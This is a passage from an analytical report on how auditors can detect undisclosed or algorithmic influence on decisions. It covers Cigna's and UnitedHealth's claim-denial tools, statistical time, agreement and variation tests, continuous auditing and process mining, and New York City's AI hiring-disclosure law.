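Cigna called the figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions, but gave no alternative. The number of refusals still puts an upper limit on the average time per claim. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which had about 40 eight-hour working days, or 320 hours. Even if she did nothing else, she had at most 9.5 seconds per claim, which is long enough to compare two codes but not to read a patient's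 history.

In a reply published on 27 July 2023, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and "does not involve algorithms, artificial intelligence, or machine learning". If the 94% rate applied in early 2022, the 300,000 refusals came from about 5 million claims. Cigna added that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and that nobody goes without care because the check happens after treatment.

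Cigna can reasonably deny that PxDx is AI, because a fixed list of matching codes is not AI in the usual sense. Its denial that PxDx is an algorithm is much harder to accept, since a rule for matching codes is an algorithm. Cigna (2025) repeated that denial in its formal answer to the lawsuit, but admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services are medically necessary.

The 1.2 seconds also do not show that the refusals were wrong. A former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx said it identified claims the company had a right to refuse. But at least one refusal was wrong. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that confirmed a deficiency, and reversed its decision only after an outside doctor reviewed the case seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against PxDx refusals, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence that the rest were right.

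In March 2025, the court hearing the lawsuit dismissed half of the original plaintiffs and the main claim for unpaid benefits. It let the remaining plaintiffs argue that Cigna broke its duty to members under federal benefits law, and let two of them also argue that it broke California's law on unfair competition. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the plaintiffs' deadline for asking to represent all affected members. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

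### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

UnitedHealth's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people. In 2020 UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, searches a database of 6 million patients for similar cases and predicts how long someone will need to stay in a nursing home.

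The health news site STAT investigated the algorithm in 2023, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT* reproduces the reporting. In one case, the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days for an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, another naviHealth customer, stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. A judge later found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

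STAT also obtained documents about staff targets. According to the AI Incident Database, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted days, and narrowed the margin to 1% in 2023. For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, those margins are about 12 hours and 4 hours. One case manager said the company fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork. *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) reports that when staff argued that patients needed longer stays, the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm.

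The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* describes the 1% as an overall target, which could mean an average across many patients. If five patients leave five days earlier than predicted and five leave five days later, the average stay matches the average prediction, although no individual stay matches its own. An auditor therefore needs the difference between the predicted and actual stay for each patient.

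If the documents are accurate, the targets required staff to follow nH Predict's predictions closely, at least on average, whoever formally made the decision. This makes it hard to believe UnitedHealth's statement that the tool is a guide for families and care providers and that nobody uses it to decide coverage.

### What the rise in refusals shows

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) reported that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while the company was introducing several automated tools. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019.

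These figures show that the company's decisions changed a great deal, but not that nH Predict caused the change. The overall rate includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, and naviHealth gave the court evidence that it does not use nH Predict for either. Yet UnitedHealthcare refused 66% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals in June 2024, according to government inspectors' figures quoted in a letter to the company from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). The average among 16 smaller insurers was 41%. A stricter policy or another tool could explain the gap.

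The nursing-home figures are stronger evidence against nH Predict because UnitedHealthcare began using it in July 2019, before most of the rise. But other things happened at the same time, including the pandemic and a change in the company's ownership of naviHealth.

At Humana, another large insurer, the refusal rate for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of this care and taught staff how to explain refusals. The subcommittee could not tell how much Humana used automation in refusals. Training alone may be able to cause a jump that an auditor would otherwise blame on AI.

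The central claim in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth is that an algorithm made decisions that the company's coverage documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make. In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled that any change in the company's practices when it began using nH Predict is "directly relevant". UnitedHealth must hand over documents from 2017 onwards, including some on staff incentives and its internal AI review board, but not the algorithm's code or data. The court has not yet decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage. In August, the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a late defence.

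### Testing the time spent

A time test compares the time staff spent on decisions with the minimum they needed to read the files. The auditor can measure this minimum by timing experienced colleagues on similar files and using the fastest careful reader's time, so that any error favours the staff. If staff had a total time T and each file takes at least m to read, they can have read at most T / m files. If they made N decisions, they made at least N − T / m of them without fully reading the file.

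The result for Cigna depends on what a proper review involves:

| Minimum time per claim | Claims the doctors could review in 100 hours, out of 300,000 | Claims the doctor with 121,000 refusals could review in 320 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 72,000 (24%) | all of them |
| 20 seconds | 18,000 (6%) | 57,600 (48%) |
| 4 minutes | 1,500 (0.5%) | 4,800 (4%) |

Five seconds might be enough for a doctor who has memorised the policy and only compares codes. Twenty seconds would allow a quick look at the policy and the claim. The four-minute figure comes from Cigna's own records for a different task, approving expensive care in advance, as described in an article republished by the doctors' group PNHP. Four minutes is probably longer than a doctor needs to review a claim for a vitamin D test.

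Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office signs 40 decisions in the last ten minutes of the day, and each file takes at least four minutes to read. The caseworker may have signed without reading the files, or may have read them earlier and signed them together. The auditor can check the computer logs to see how long the files were open. If they were open for 170 minutes in total, there was enough time to read all 40. If they were open for only 25 minutes, the caseworker could have read at most six, and the auditor should ask about the other 34.

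Other innocent explanations need different checks. A claim with no signature can take 30 seconds to refuse, so the auditor should set a separate minimum for each type of claim. A colleague may have read the file and written a summary, or the caseworker may have read a printed copy. Managers may be pushing staff to hurry. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a doctor who said that Cigna had threatened to fire her for working too slowly. She had been reading medical studies and correcting errors in patients' files.

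The time test is therefore good at detecting unread files but poor at detecting AI. A caseworker can approve claims in seconds without AI, or leave a file open for ten minutes while a chatbot decides the claim. An approved tool can also save time legitimately. UnitedHealthcare found in 2021 that one of its tools cut review times by six to ten minutes, although a doctor or nurse still had to verify the evidence. An office that introduces such a tool has to measure the minimum review time again.

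### Testing agreement with a tool

An agreement test measures how often staff reach the same decision as a tool. A high rate alone is weak evidence that staff used the tool. If caseworkers and a tool each independently allowed a random 80% of claims, they would agree on about 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The auditor also needs to know how often staff would agree with the tool without seeing its output, and can estimate this from decisions made before the output arrived or from staff who have no access to it.

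Suppose the benefits office has approved an assistant only for summarising letters, and the auditor suspects that caseworkers also ask it whether to allow claims. The auditor has the assistant decide 400 random claims from before its introduction and finds that it agrees with the caseworkers on 78%. For 400 recent claims, the figure is 90%. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 400 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 400) ≈ 0.026

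The rise of 12 percentage points in agreement is more than four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Caseworkers used to disagree with the assistant on 22% of claims and now disagree on 10%, a drop of more than half.

New guidance could also raise agreement if it brought the caseworkers' decisions closer to the assistant's. A single rule change can alter thousands of decisions. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to its PxDx list in 2014, for example, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year. A comparison with staff who lack access to the assistant helps to separate the two causes. If their agreement with it also rose by 8 points, the guidance probably explains 8 points of the 12-point rise and the assistant at most 4.

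Agreement can also rise because reviewers are better trained, the claims are easier, or the tool is right. UnitedHealthcare tested another model in 2021 and recorded faster handling and more refusals. According to the minutes of the meeting, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, but the company had a financial interest in believing it. An auditor could check by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of the changed decisions without knowing which came from the model.

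If the tool was trained on the office's old decisions, it will agree with them unusually often. The baseline will then be too high, and the test may miss real influence. The auditor should use old claims that the tool's developers did not have.

Secret chatbot use is harder to test for because the auditor doesn't know which chatbot staff use or what they ask it. The auditor can try a few popular chatbots with simple questions, but their answers may differ from those staff received. Rare use is also hard to detect. To detect a 12-point rise with the 5% error rates used for the Victorian sample sizes, the auditor needs about 200 claims from each period. If staff consult the chatbot on only a tenth of claims, the rise shrinks to 1.2 points and the auditor needs about 25,000 claims from each period.

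### Testing whether decisions have become more alike

Caseworkers differ in how strict they are. If they all start to follow the same chatbot, these differences should shrink, because one model's judgements can be uniform, as GPT-4o's scores for conference papers were. A variation test compares the spread of refusal rates between caseworkers before and after AI tools became available. The auditor does not need to know which tool the caseworkers use.

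Some of the spread is chance. Suppose 20 caseworkers each decide 200 randomly assigned claims and refuse 30% on average. Even if they were all equally strict, their refusal rates would have a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The auditor removes this part by subtracting the variances:

| Period | Observed standard deviation | Expected from chance | Real differences between caseworkers |
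|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 8 points | 3.2 points | √(8² − 3.2²) ≈ 7.3 points |
| Now | 4 points | 3.2 points | √(4² − 3.2²) ≈ 2.4 points |

The real differences have fallen by about two-thirds. With 20 caseworkers in each period, chance alone would halve the observed spread well under 1% of the time. With only five caseworkers, this would happen more than 5% of the time, so the test is of little use for a small team.

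Offices often try to make their decisions more consistent, so a smaller spread in caseworkers' refusal rates may mean that they succeeded. A new checklist, better training or the departure of two unusually strict caseworkers could each explain it. The auditor should compare the date of the change with the dates of these events and leave out anyone who did not work both before and after the change. The claims also need to be randomly assigned, since a caseworker who handles only difficult claims will refuse more claims without being any stricter.

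The test can also miss AI use by only some staff. If half of the caseworkers follow a chatbot that refuses 45% of claims while the others still refuse 30%, the spread may grow. An auditor could chart each caseworker's refusal rate over time to see the split and decide whose decisions to examine first.

### What auditors have published

No auditor appears to have published a time, agreement or variation test for hidden generative AI. The closest examples are two June 2026 reports in which the inspector general of the US health department compared refusal rates across insurers. According to the Senate subcommittee's letter, naviHealth refused nursing-home care to people who already lived in nursing homes nearly 50% more often than other Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare also reversed 99.7% of the nursing-home refusals that patients appealed. This suggests serious problems with the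 original decisions, although the patients who appealed may have had the strongest cases.

The inspectors wrote that it was "unclear" why some insurers refused so much more often than others. They compared organisations, so their figures cannot show whether an algorithm influenced the people making the decisions. The subcommittee had recommended in 2024 that Medicare's administrators target audits at insurers whose refusal rates rise notably. Such audits could include the three tests, because insurers hold the decision times, the predictions and the reviewers' names.

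Neither lawsuit has produced a public measurement of how much a tool changes decisions. The benefits office could measure this with a small experiment in which different caseworkers decide 200 randomly chosen recent claims again, under supervision and without AI. Where the two decisions differ, the auditor would check which one matches a chatbot's.

Suppose the original and new decisions differ on 40 claims, and the chatbot agrees with the original decision on 30 and the new one on 10. If AI had played no part, the split should be close to 20 and 20, and 30 or more agreements with the original decision would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times. Easy claims and new guidance cannot explain the result, because both groups decided the same claims under the same rules. Supervision might still make people decide differently, so the office should first try the experiment on claims decided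 before November 2022, for which the split should be about even.

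## Purchasing records: continuous auditing and slow growth

An auditor who compares this year's decisions with last year's may not find a change until many months after it began. Continuous auditing repeats the same test every night or month. Researchers developed it on billing and purchasing records, and in one field study it found breaches that a bank's own auditors had missed. Neither of the two main field studies tested for AI use, and no auditor appears to have published a continuous test for undisclosed AI use. An office can still adapt the methods, but it has to compare each month with a fixed baseline, because a recent average would rise along with AI use and hide a gradual increase.

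### Predicting the records and planting errors

AT&T built one of the first continuous auditing systems at its Bell Laboratories. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018, a reprint of their 1991 paper) describes how the system drew key figures from large paperless systems and displayed them on an auditor's workstation.

Later researchers added statistical models of how one record should lead to another. If a hospital orders 1,000 boxes of gloves, about 1,000 boxes should arrive some days later, and a payment for them should follow. Accountants call such a model a continuity equation. It is an analytical procedure that a computer can repeat every day.

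Researchers can test how well a model detects errors by planting errors of known size and counting how many it flags. Kogan, Alles, Vasarhelyi and Wu did this in 2014 with a healthcare firm's purchasing data. The results depend heavily on the size of the planted errors and on how large a difference between prediction and record triggers an alarm. In the invented example below, a model's daily predictions are typically wrong by 20% (one standard deviation) even when the records are correct.

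| Planted error in the day's figure | Chance of an alarm if the limit is 2 standard deviations | Chance of an alarm if the limit is 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 7.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 69% | 31% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 98% |

The first row shows the false positive rate. A limit of 2 standard deviations produces about 11 false alarms in 250 working days and misses 93% of the 10% errors. The stricter limit produces fewer than one false alarm a year but misses more than two-thirds of the 50% errors. Neither limit is useful for detecting small errors, however many days the auditor tests separately.

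Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Design and evaluation of an advanced continuous data level auditing system*, tested a three-layer system on a construction company's journal entries and found that it made audits more effective and efficient. A purchasing model has a large advantage over a model of office letters because a delivery either matches its order or does not. The benefits office could still copy the planting step. Each month it could add 20 letters that staff wrote with AI under supervision to its test batch. It would record how many of the 20 the detector flags and leave all 20 out of the monthly count. This would show whether the detector's sensitivity is falling as staff move to newer AI models.

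### Reconstructing the steps of a purchase

Process mining uses an event log, a set of time-stamped computer records, to reconstruct the steps that people actually followed. *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, by Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, illustrates its value with an invoice dated 10 February for $120. The log shows that Mike entered it on 12 February for $100. Twenty minutes later John changed the amount to $120, and he signed the invoice a minute after that. Someone who saw only the finished invoice would not know about the change or the false date.

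They then built a log from the purchasing system of a European financial services firm. First they interviewed staff to list the steps of a purchase: creating the order, changing it, signing it, releasing it, recording the goods, recording the invoice and paying. They then followed each line of an order separately through these steps, because a signature covers the whole order but a payment refers to a single line.

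The log covered 10,000 order lines. The most common sequence of steps accounted for 3,066 of them, and eight sequences accounted for 91%. The remaining 900 or so lines followed unusual sequences, so they were natural candidates for a closer look. The researchers also tested specific rules on every line. Each payment followed an invoice with the same reference number, and different people always signed and released the order. But in 21 cases the person who released the order also recorded the arrival of the goods, because nobody had set up the software to prevent it.

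The computer tested all 10,000 lines, whereas a random sample can easily miss violations as rare as 21 in 10,000. By the discovery-sampling formula, a sample of 60 lines has only about a 12% chance of including one, and an auditor would need roughly 1,400 lines for a 95% chance.

In *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014) applied process mining to purchasing data from a leading global bank. They found payments without approval, breaches of the rules that divide duties between employees, and breaches of the bank's own procedures. The bank's internal auditors had missed these anomalies when they examined the same data by conventional methods. An earlier paper by the same team, *Process mining of event logs in internal auditing* (2012), reported a similar result from a major European financial services provider.

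This is good evidence that a log can add to a conventional audit, but weaker evidence about how often process mining is right, because nobody planted violations or counted those it missed. Some of the anomalies may have had innocent explanations. Fluxicon's *Case Study* (2023) describes a purchasing audit in which the invoice came before the order in about 7% of purchases. The auditors took this as a sign that some employees had bought things without authorisation. In another 1.4% of cases, no steps followed the order, apparently because staff had cancelled it without recording the cancellation.

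### What an event log could show about AI

The most direct use of purchasing records is to search them for AI suppliers. An invoice for a chatbot subscription with no earlier purchase order suggests someone bought the tool before anyone approved it. The search will miss free tools, tools employees pay for themselves, and AI features in software the office already buys.

Process mining could also be useful on decision records. When a claim arrives at the benefits office, the caseworker might normally open the medical report, draft the reasons, save the decision and send the letter. The office might have approved an AI assistant only for summarising letters, but a log could show that some caseworkers now call it after opening the report and save a decision a minute later without drafting anything. The finished file would look complete, but the order of the steps would give the auditor a reason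 to ask what the assistant had produced.

Chiu and Jans, in *Process Mining of Event Logs*, checked every case in a real event log for unusual sequences, breaches of segregation of duties, employees involved in several possible violations, and suspicious timing. Each analysis has a counterpart in detecting undisclosed AI. The timing analysis is similar to the decision-time tests used on insurers. The employee analysis needs the most care, because a caseworker who handles more claims than colleagues will have more unusual sequences by chance.

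A new sequence is still only indirect evidence of AI use. Caseworkers may have stopped drafting reasons because a new form does not require them. The office's log, like the Victorian web logs, also cannot record chatbot use on a personal phone.

### Adding up small excesses

Suppose the office tests 500 letters a month and its detector has always flagged about 2% of them, or 10 letters. If the flags are independent, chance moves the count by about three in either direction in a typical month. The simplest monitoring rule is to raise an alarm when a month's count is more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means 20 or more flags. Three consecutive months with 16, 17 and 18 flags would not trigger an alarm, although such a run would be very unlikely if nothing had changed.

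A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total of small excesses. Each month the auditor adds the number of flags to the total, subtracts a reference value, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

The reference value depends on the rise that the auditor wants to detect, here from 10 flags a month to 20. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, then a count of x is 2ˣ × e⁻¹⁰ times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. This ratio is above 1 when:

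x > 10 / ln 2 ≈ 14.4

A month with 15 flags or more therefore favours the higher rate and adds to the total, while a month with 14 or fewer reduces it. With a threshold of 6, four months might look like this:

| Month | Flags | Flags minus 14.4 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | +2.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 16 | +1.6 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 19 | +4.6 | 8.8 (alarm) |

No single month reached 20 flags, so the simple rule would have stayed silent. On average, the two rules compare as follows:

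| True average number of flags a month | Average time to an alarm with the cumulative-sum chart | Average time to an alarm with the limit of 20 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no change) | about 33 years | about 24 years |
| 15 | about 6 months | 8 months |
| 20 | about 2 months | about 2 months |

The chart is hardly better than the simple rule at detecting a sudden doubling, but it helps more with smaller rises that persist. An office that mainly worries about a rise to 15 flags can lower the reference value to 5 / ln 1.5, or 12.3. If it also raises the threshold to 10.5, false alarms remain about as rare and the average delay in detecting that rise falls to around five months.

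A large organisation may need a limit as strict as one false alarm in 33 years, because with a separate chart for each of 30 departments it would still get about one a year. The 33-year interval holds only if the baseline is right. If the office estimates the 2% from 6,000 old letters, the true average could easily be 11 flags a month, and false alarms would then come about every ten years.

Flags that arrive in clusters are a bigger problem, because one new caseworker whose natural style resembles AI text could add five flags every month. Before settling on a threshold, the auditor should test it by running the chart on several years of old letters. If the chart raises more alarms than the calculation predicts, the threshold is too low for that office.

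A team that writes 50 letters a month takes ten months to produce as much evidence as the 500-letter office produces in one. Small teams should therefore share a chart, even though this makes it harder to tell which team a rise began in.

The auditor can chart other monthly counts in the same way, such as visits to AI websites or decisions saved in under a minute. Each count needs its own baseline and reference value. Separate charts could catch different kinds of use. For example, a caseworker who retypes a chatbot's recommendation may never trigger the text detector but may start deciding claims much faster.

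### How a moving baseline hides slow growth

Many monitoring systems compare each month with the average of the previous 12, so that an old, harmless change doesn't set off alarms forever. But when AI use grows slowly, the average rises too, so the growth may not set off an alarm.

Suppose the flag rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. The 12 months in the average are between 1 and 12 months old, so their average age is 6.5 months, and the average lags behind the current rate by:

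6.5 × 0.1 = 0.65 percentage points

The standard deviation of a monthly rate at the start is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500), or about 0.63 points. The current month is 0.65 points above the average, or only about one standard deviation, which happens by chance roughly one month in six. The gap stays the same as long as growth continues at the same speed, even after five years, when 8% of letters would trigger a flag.

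With a fixed baseline, the gap keeps growing. After two years the rate has reached 4.4%, which is 2.4 points above the original 2%, or nearly four standard deviations:

| Baseline in month 24 | Expected flags | Actual average | Flags needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous 12 months | 18.75 | 22 | 32 | 3% |
| Fixed at the original rate | 10 | 22 | 20 | 69% |

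The table uses the simple rule of three standard deviations. With the moving baseline, it takes 32 flags to trigger an alarm because the expected count and its chance variation have both grown. There may still be an occasional alarm during the two years, but the auditor would see one odd month just above a recent average and could easily dismiss it. A cumulative-sum chart with the fixed baseline would probably trigger an alarm within the first year.

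The moving average also adjusts to sudden changes. If the flag rate doubles in January and stays there, by the following January all 12 months in the average are at the doubled rate. An auditor who missed or dismissed the early alarms would get no further warning.

If all the original flags were false and the detector catches 60% of AI text, a flag rate of 4.4% implies a prevalence of (4.4 − 2) / (60 − 2), or about 4%. So by the time the fixed baseline produces a clear signal, about one letter in 25 may contain AI text.

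A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, because any lasting change in the flag rate looks suspicious, even if a new template or detector update caused it. The auditor should run each new detector version on the original baseline letters, and test each new template by having staff write letters with it under supervision and without AI. If either change raises the flag rate, the auditor can adjust the baseline by that amount and record the reason. Adjusting it merely because the rate has stayed high would make it a moving baseline again.

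### Who reviews the alarms

If an office runs 20 different tests every night, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 50 false alarms in 250 working days. If there are also five real problems and each triggers one alarm, 10 of every 11 alarms will be false, and the reviewer will soon learn to expect alarms to be false.

Excessive alarms have been a persistent problem in ordinary continuous auditing. Alles, Brennan and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls*, describe a pilot system at the engineering company Siemens and identify preventing floods of alarms as a critical task. They arranged the alarms in a hierarchy and sent each one to people according to their role. Process mining can make the problem worse. In answers published by the BPM Conference, Mieke Jans said that comparing a log with the prescribed process turns up more deviations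 than auditors can inspect by hand, so auditors must either sample the deviations or find a partly automatic way to sort them.

Jans and Hosseinpour (2018), in *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, propose that an auditor classify some of the deviations and a machine learning program use these decisions to classify others. The program can return cases it can't classify with confidence to the auditor. They prefer this to checking only a sample of the deviations, because they think sampling undermines the point of testing every transaction.

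The proposal suits purchasing better than undisclosed AI use, because an auditor can usually establish whether a payment had approval but may never learn whether a caseworker consulted a chatbot. If the auditor classifies doubtful cases by suspicion, the program will repeat those suspicions across thousands of files. For AI use, a few charts with high thresholds are probably a better start than a long list of nightly tests.

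The benefits office should send its alarms to an internal auditor first. The team's manager can say whether a template, a rule or the staff changed that month, and is often the only person who knows. But the manager should not be able to close an alarm alone, because a manager who has quietly tolerated AI use has a reason to find an innocent explanation. A second auditor could recheck a random sample of dismissed alarms each year, and occasionally plant a false rise in the data to see whether anyone investigates it.

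### What monitoring does to staff privacy

In their earlier paper, Jans and colleagues compare an event log to a surveillance camera, except that a computer can check everything in the log. They think deterrence may be the greatest benefit, since employees who know they are monitored have a reason to follow the rules.

The main objection to using logs this way is how closely they monitor employees. A log that records every document they open and every pause between decisions is not very different from a camera over their shoulder all day, which few would accept. If staff respond by moving to their own phones, deterrence can also weaken the evidence, as blocking ChatGPT did in Victoria, and make claimants' data less safe.

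An auditor can chart slow growth using only the monthly numbers of letters and flags, without names or any record of what people typed into a chatbot. The office can keep identities in a separate file and let a named auditor open it only after an alarm. It should take legal advice before it starts, and tell staff what it records, how long it keeps the records and who can see them.

### Which fields the log must contain

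According to the computer scientist van der Aalst, in *Event Logs*, process mining assumes that each recorded event refers to a case, an activity and a point in time. Jans and colleagues also recorded who performed each activity. An audit for undisclosed AI involvement needs at least two more fields:

| Field | Example | What the auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Claim number | Link the steps of one decision |
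| Activity | "Opened medical report" | See that someone skipped a step |
| Time set by the system | 14:02 on 3 March | Put the steps in order |
| Person | A staff code | Check who did which steps |
| AI function used | Assistant, "summarise" | Separate approved uses from others |
| Version of the detector and the template | Detector 4.1, letter form B | Tell a change in the test from a change in the writing |

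The system has to record the time automatically, because caseworkers can enter it incorrectly. The staff code can also identify the wrong person, since people usually log in once and a colleague may then use the same computer. The entry for the AI function exists only if the assistant's supplier records it and gives the office access, so the office should ask for this before signing the contract.

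Even a good system may not have kept the data. Jans and colleagues note that companies often switch off part of the logging to save computing power, and that extracting a usable log from business software takes considerable manual work. A fixed baseline adds to the difficulty because the office needs the same fields from years ago. If it deletes web logs after six months, it cannot compare this year's visits with those of 2022.

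An office without old logs can start logging now and use the first year as its baseline, but that baseline will include any AI use already under way. If staff already use AI in 5% of letters, the chart can show growth beyond that 5% but not the 5% itself, so the office still needs a random sample of files to estimate where it started.

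## AI registers and hiring notices: testing whether disclosure is complete

An event log covers only the systems that someone has connected to it, so an auditor also needs a way to find AI tools that nobody has mentioned. Many governments now keep registers of the AI they use, and New York City makes some employers publish notices about automated hiring tools. Auditors who checked such lists against contracts, interviews and questionnaires have repeatedly found systems missing.

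### Why the direction of the test matters

Suppose the benefits office keeps a register of 12 AI systems. An auditor who picks entries from the register and then looks for each system tests whether the entries are true. The auditor might learn that staff stopped using one system last year, or that another does more than its entry describes. But even checking all 12 entries cannot reveal a thirteenth system, because every check starts from something the office has already disclosed.

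A completeness test is meant to find systems missing from the register. The auditor starts with evidence that would exist whether or not a system had been registered, such as an invoice, a contract, network traffic or a caseworker's account of the job, and then checks whether the register lists that system.

The direction of the test also determines what a sample can show. If the auditor draws 59 entries at random from a long register and all are accurate, discovery sampling gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the entries are wrong. If the auditor instead draws 59 AI products at random from supplier invoices and finds them all in the register, the same arithmetic gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the AI products the office pays for are missing from it, though neither sample would reveal unregistered free chatbots, which have no invoices.

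### What New York's hiring law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences in results between sexes and between racial and ethnic groups. The employer must also post a summary of this bias audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

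The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched for the required bias audits and notices in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted a bias audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

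Nobody knows how many of the employers used a tool that the law covers, so the findings don't show that about 95% of them broke the law. The share of covered employers that had posted an audit would be 100% if only those 14 used such a tool, but 10% if 140 did. In the parliamentary study, a missing disclosure was informative because a detector had supplied separate evidence of AI, which the students did not have.

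The researchers list seven reasons why a search might find nothing. Only some of them involve a breach:

| Why the search found nothing | Does the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Depends on how much weight it gives the output |
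| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has a bias audit but keeps it private | Yes |
| It sends notices by email or post | No |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

The researchers also emailed employers to ask what the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied bias audits that the students had not found. If the students missed audits at that rate among all the employers where they found none, they missed about 29, which is more than the study counted. The real number is probably lower, because employers with audits to show had more reason to reply. The 5% rate may also be too high for employers in general, because the researchers had added employers already known to have posted audits to the list from which they drew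 their sample.

The posted audits probably also make the tools look fairer than they are. They contain 386 impact ratios, each comparing one group's success rate with that of the most successful group. Only nine were below 0.8, a common warning level for discrimination. But bias auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

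### What the State Comptroller's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

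If all 17 are real and include the one the department found, the department's review had a sensitivity of about 6%. Sampling risk cannot explain the difference, because both teams reviewed the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published bias audits. An employer that used a tool and posted nothing could not have been among them, so 17 out of 32 is not an estimate of how many New York employers hide their use of AI. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

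The department relied on complaints to find such employers. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the department had received none in the law's first 14 months. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post about the Comptroller's audit, reports two complaints in two years. It adds that only 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's helpline reached the right department.

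Misrouted calls explain little of the shortage of complaints. If real callers got through as often as the auditors did, two recorded complaints would imply about eight attempts. With only twelve test calls, the true share that get through could be as low as 5.5%, but even that would imply only about 36 attempts in two years. A more likely explanation is that rejected applicants seldom know whether software played a part, so they don't know whether they have grounds to complain.

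The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence, because its methods could hardly have found any. It agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints.

The Comptroller's auditors had started to search federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that make or use hiring tools. *Null Compliance* had said that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the auditors concluded that the department can do so, though it rarely does.

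A proper completeness test would sample from all employers that advertise jobs in the city. If one in ten used a covered tool without posting an audit, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The department would have to see each sampled employer's hiring software in use and ask how much weight its output carries, because a website search would show neither. Starting from suppliers' customer lists would be quicker, since most employers that use these tools lease them. Other regulators will soon need such tests, including in Illinois, which has required notices about AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

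### US federal inventories

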